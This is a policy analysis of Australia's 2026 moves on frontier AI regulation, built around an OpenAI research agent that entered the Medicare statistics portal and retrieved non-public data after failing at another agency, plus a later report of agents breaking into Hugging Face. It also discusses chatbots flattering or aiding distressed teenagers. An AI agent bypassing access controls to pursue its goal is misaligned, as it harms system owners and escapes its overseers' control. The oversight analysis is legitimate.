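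But companies can easily limit other protections, such as age checks, to one country. Foreign laws also give Australian regulators no right to see a company's test results or to hear about an incident in Australia. The EU's and California's rules could not be relied on to prevent OpenAI's three-month silence about the Medicare portal, for example. Australia can sensibly leave much of the expensive testing of models to larger countries, but it needs its own rules on reporting, age checks and help for users in distress.

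The social media age limit is the best evidence that a small country can lead. Platforms complied rather than leave Australia, and eSafety reported in January 2026 that they had restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Albanese said in July that more than 20 nations had introduced similar limits or were doing so. Walsh also credits the age limit with inspiring legal changes abroad (Information Age, *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*).

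Albanese's count includes countries that had not finished introducing their limits, and some might have acted without Australia's example. The count also does not measure whether the limits make children safer. An age limit is easier to copy than an AI law because anyone can understand it and a platform can apply it without redesigning its product. Even so, the spread of age limits shows how Australia could influence AI companies despite its small market. A company can ignore one small market, but would find it much harder to ignore twenty countries that all required it to test chatbots on long conversations with distressed teenagers. Australia would have a better chance of persuading other countries to adopt such a rule if it had already done so.

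## The regulator and binding duties announced in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, and a regulator to enforce them. Less than a year earlier his government had published a National AI Plan that relied on existing law, and ministers had defended that approach against Walsh. The new duties would give Walsh part of the dedicated AI law he wanted. But they would bind only the developers of the most advanced models, and by early December the government had not put a bill to parliament.

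### The standards announced in July

The government's first steps towards new AI laws concerned data centres and copyright. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Albanese promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, which Information Age called a "significant policy pivot". The government had published expectations for large data centres in March, and the standards would make those expectations mandatory. Albanese said the owners of the next large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connections, and add at least as much energy to the grid as they draw from it. They would also have to pay for any extra water infrastructure. A law would give writers, musicians, artists and journalists control over whether AI companies train on their work, and at what price.

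Albanese set up the Office of AI the same day to coordinate the drafting. Its job is partly to promote the industry, since its tasks include helping to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*.

None of this would have required OpenAI to test a model or report a failure. Albanese mentioned the digital duty of care and the risks chatbots pose to children, but described these as matters already being worked on elsewhere in government. He also said he did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether.

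### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on Friday 19 June, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Some reports give the date as 18 June, probably because it was still that day in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

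OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

The incident seems to have been less serious than headlines about a hack of Medicare suggest. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the website's internal files and settings, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. This is OpenAI's own finding, though Albanese also described the direct implications as minor. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might have compromised three other government systems.

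The delay before anyone senior in Canberra knew was more alarming.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
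| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |

A legal duty to report incidents rapidly would mainly have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would have done less to shorten the preceding 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Companies would also need a duty to monitor their agents, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

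The government was responsible for the last nine days. The AI Safety Institute, whose job includes watching for new risks from advanced AI, found out no sooner than the prime minister's office. A new regulator will need a reporting channel that is staffed at night and on weekends.

Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations later in September and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken too long to disclose it. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company also promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks.

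### What the rapid review recommended

In September the government asked federal agencies for a rapid review of how it handles cyber incidents caused by AI. It released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them.

One of the main recommendations was that the government consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Accepting it commits the government only to considering such a requirement. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. Albanese went further in his announcement that day, saying companies would have to report.

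The review also asked agencies to consider changing the criminal law. One option was criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI regulation. Another, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), was a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit this offence if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

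Criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended or knew, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break into anything. According to McGuirk, it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Several Australian AI experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted, but when a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors could consider whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care with the agent, without having to find an employee who intended the break-in. Australia already has an offence that works this way for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials.

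"Reasonable steps" would need to be defined. A court might think it unreasonable for a company to run an agent on the open internet without the safeguards it puts on its public models. A company that had used every known safeguard and still lost control of an agent would be harder to judge, and the threat of prosecution would do the least good in such cases.

The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders can't check that, and the agencies were reviewing arrangements they help to run. The emails tabled two weeks later are less reassuring about how quickly a warning moves through the government.

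### What frontier companies would have to do

The duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. EconoTimes counts six duties, but press reports divide them differently. McGuirk, Xinhua and White (*Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*) together describe the five in the table below. White also lists extra cybersecurity safeguards, which may be the sixth duty or part of the security controls.

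| Duty | Closest dropped guardrail | Bearing on Walsh's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and manage serious risks | Risk management | Could cover harm to teenagers, depending on which risks count as serious |
| Maintain security controls through development and deployment | Data, but only in part | Fits his warning about AI agents and critical infrastructure |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Testing, and proof of compliance | Companies could no longer be the only judges of their own products |
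| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | None | Would bring failures to light sooner |
| Keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks | Accountability | Would give outside experts something to check, if companies must publish them |

The new plan is stronger than the old one on independent evaluation. In 2024, the industry department had not decided who would check compliance with the guardrails, and developers might have assessed themselves. Officials now say the AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models. The regulator could penalise a company that refused to allow an evaluation, whereas at present the institute can only ask for permission.

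Incident reporting is also new. Under the guardrails, companies would have shared information with one another and kept records for a regulator to inspect, but a regulator has to know that something went wrong before it asks for them.

The government has dropped the parts of the guardrails that would have helped people affected by AI decisions. The reported duties don't require companies to tell people that AI is making a decision about them or to give them a way to challenge it. The reports also don't mention a requirement for human oversight of AI systems, which is surprising because the breach involved an agent acting without it.

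It is also not settled which companies the duties would cover. According to McGuirk, the government uses "frontier AI" to mean only the most advanced models at the time. In 2024 the industry department considered a fixed threshold based on the number of calculations used in training. A relative definition keeps up with the technology better than a fixed number, but a company can't be sure it is covered until somebody sets a cutoff. The definition could also leave out a smaller developer whose model is as good as the leading ones were a year or two earlier. Such a model might still be able to break into a badly protected website.

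The breach shows why the duties need to cover development as well as deployment. OpenAI had not released the agent to anyone, so a law that covered only products on sale in Australia would not have applied to it. The promised security controls apply at every stage, which solves the problem for companies that do business in Australia. But a developer with no Australian customers could still run an agent that attacks an Australian website, and an Australian regulator would find it hard to punish that developer.

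The government has said penalties will be significant but has not given amounts. The digital duty of care, by comparison, will carry fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. A much smaller maximum would mean little to OpenAI, although the company also has a reputation to protect and might lose government customers if it hid another breach.

The European Union and California already have duties similar to most of Australia's new ones, so Albanese's description of Australia as "the first mover in this space" is true of few of them. Acting later has an advantage, because a company that already meets the earlier duties has less reason to leave Australia over the new ones.

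### Job applicants and children

The duties would do almost nothing for a job applicant whom a biased program ranks last. The company that sells the program is unlikely to be a frontier developer, even if it built the program on a model rented from one. That developer would have to manage serious risks from the model, but the announcement concerns safety and security, and an employer's unfair shortlist is a very different harm from an agent breaking into government websites. Without the guardrails, the applicant still has to rely on discrimination law and whatever the employer puts in its privacy policy.

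Children who use ChatGPT might benefit, because OpenAI is clearly a frontier company and the institute could test how the company's models respond to a distressed teenager over a long conversation. Whether OpenAI would have to act on the results depends on what "serious risks" means. If the term covers only cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it will exclude flattery and emotional dependence.

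The definition of an incident matters as much. A chatbot that helps a teenager plan his suicide is literally misaligned, because OpenAI's own rules forbid it to encourage or enable self-harm. A broad definition could therefore require OpenAI to report cases like Adam Raine's, or at least those its software had flagged with high confidence. But OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week discuss suicidal plans, so a careless definition could also send the regulator more private conversations than it can handle and seriously harm those users' privacy. Reports would be more useful if they were limited to cases in which the chatbot gave dangerous help.

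A chatbot that agrees with a lonely girl for months may be doing what its maker wanted, in which case there is no misaligned behaviour to report.

The duties would not cover most companion apps, because small companies make them. They would cover the frontier developer that rents out the underlying model, so the regulator might have some influence over what app companies can make the model do. Otherwise, the government has left the protection of children to the digital duty of care, which parliament passed two weeks after Albanese's announcement and which applies to chatbots whether or not their makers are frontier developers. This division is sensible, since the eSafety Commissioner knows much more about children than a new security regulator will. But a teenager's conversation with ChatGPT may concern both bodies, and somebody will need to decide which one acts on it.

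### What experts said was missing

Chetan Arora, who researches software agents at Monash University, called the duties "a genuinely good first step". In comments published in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), he credited the government with no longer relying on companies to report incidents voluntarily. His main objection was that reports come only after the harm has happened. He saw the Medicare breach as primarily a failure of permissions, because OpenAI had given an agent a vague goal and no rule about when to stop.

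Arora wants every company to document what each agent it deploys may do unsupervised, what it may do only with a person's approval, and what it must never do. An agent that is denied access would have to stop and report back. Before deploying a particularly powerful agent, the company would also have to justify giving it so much autonomy, much as engineers in dangerous industries must make a safety case before switching something on.

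His stopping rule fits the June breach closely. The agent had already failed to get the information it was seeking from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and if it had stopped there, it would never have reached the Medicare portal. But the rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because agents often meet paywalls, broken links and login pages, and one that asked for help each time would be of little use. The rule would have to distinguish looking for the same information elsewhere, which is harmless, from bypassing access controls. A company would also need to test whether its agent obeys the rule, and technical limits on what the agent can reach would be safer than instructions alone.

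Even so, Arora has identified the weakest part of the announcement. A company could write a safety framework, give the testers access and report every incident on time while its agents kept entering systems they weren't authorised to use. The duty to manage serious risks could cover this if the legislation or the regulator specified what it requires for agents.

Geoff Webb, also of Monash, wanted the government to make clear that the people who create and deploy AI systems are legally responsible for what the systems do. He argued that developers will take enough care only if they know they will be held accountable. The proposed criminal offence would provide some of that accountability, but it would not compensate anyone. A small business that lost its records to a runaway agent would still have to prove negligence or find another claim.

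The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, said that laws work only when capable professionals put them into practice, and added, "Where are those people in the plan?" The question is fair, given that the government spends about $7.5 million a year on the AI Safety Institute. Under the new law, the institute would have to evaluate models from every frontier company to a standard that could survive a court challenge. It could perhaps rely on British results for some tests, or accept evaluations from private firms whose competence it had checked. The society has an interest in rules about qualifications because it assesses and certifies technology workers, but an incompetent test could be worse than none if it led people to trust an unsafe model.

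### When the duties could become law

Reports differ on when the government will introduce a bill. In July Albanese said he aimed to introduce legislation for the Australian Standards for AI early in 2027. In November Information Age reported that the new protections would be part of those standards, which suggests the same date. In December it said only that the government would introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for the frontier duties.

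These accounts can all be right, because Albanese gave his date for a bill about data centres and copyright, four months before he announced the safety duties. Ministers may add the duties to that bill or write a separate one. A combined bill might reach parliament sooner, but a dispute over power prices or musicians' rights could then delay the safety rules too.

The duties may not take effect as soon as the bill passes. The government promised the digital duty of care in November 2024, parliament passed it two years later, and companies have another year to prepare. At the same pace, the frontier duties would start in late 2029. They will probably move faster, because the government has treated them as more urgent and Australia can borrow from similar rules already written in Europe and California.

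The guardrails are a reason for caution. When Ed Husic opened consultation on them in September 2024, he said Australians wanted stronger protections on AI and that "we've heard that, we've listened" (Australian Government, 2024). The government dropped the guardrails fifteen months later. Albanese would find it harder to abandon this promise because he made it himself and has publicly accepted the review's recommendations. But lobbyists have yet to see a draft, and the government could technically keep its promise while defining frontier AI narrowly and setting low fines.

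### Whether the breach changed the government's mind

White describes the new duties as the government's response to the June incident, and McGuirk says the same of the regulator. The timing supports both accounts. On 25 September, about a week after Albanese's office learned of the breach, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the laws planned for 2027 might require companies to report security breaches. The proposed duties also match the failures in the incident, with security controls corresponding to the poorly controlled agent and rapid notification to OpenAI's late report.

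The breach can't be the whole explanation, because the government was already considering stronger regulation before it learned of the breach. On 10 July Andrew Charlton indicated that new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement were under consideration, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). Five days later Albanese promised mandatory standards, though not for model safety. Six ministers followed with their list of safety priorities. Fraser, who had criticised the original plan, welcomed the "renewed energy" that month. By September the government had an office drafting AI legislation and a rough date for introducing it, so adding safety duties was much easier than it would have been a year earlier.

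Events overseas added to the pressure. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) places the announcement amid global unease about a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Arora mentions one at Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had also broken into.

The contribution of Walsh and the other critics is harder to judge. They had kept arguing for a binding AI law after the government abandoned the idea, and this may have helped bring about the shift in July. The reports of the November announcement don't credit them, but ministers rarely credit their critics. The breach also strengthened their case, because they had argued all along that the government should make rules before harm occurred.

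Most likely, the government was already drifting towards more regulation, and the breach determined when it acted on model safety and what it proposed. If the critics had been the main influence, the duties would probably look more like the guardrails, covering job applicants and explicitly mentioning children. Albanese instead proposed a law that fits the one incident that had embarrassed his government.
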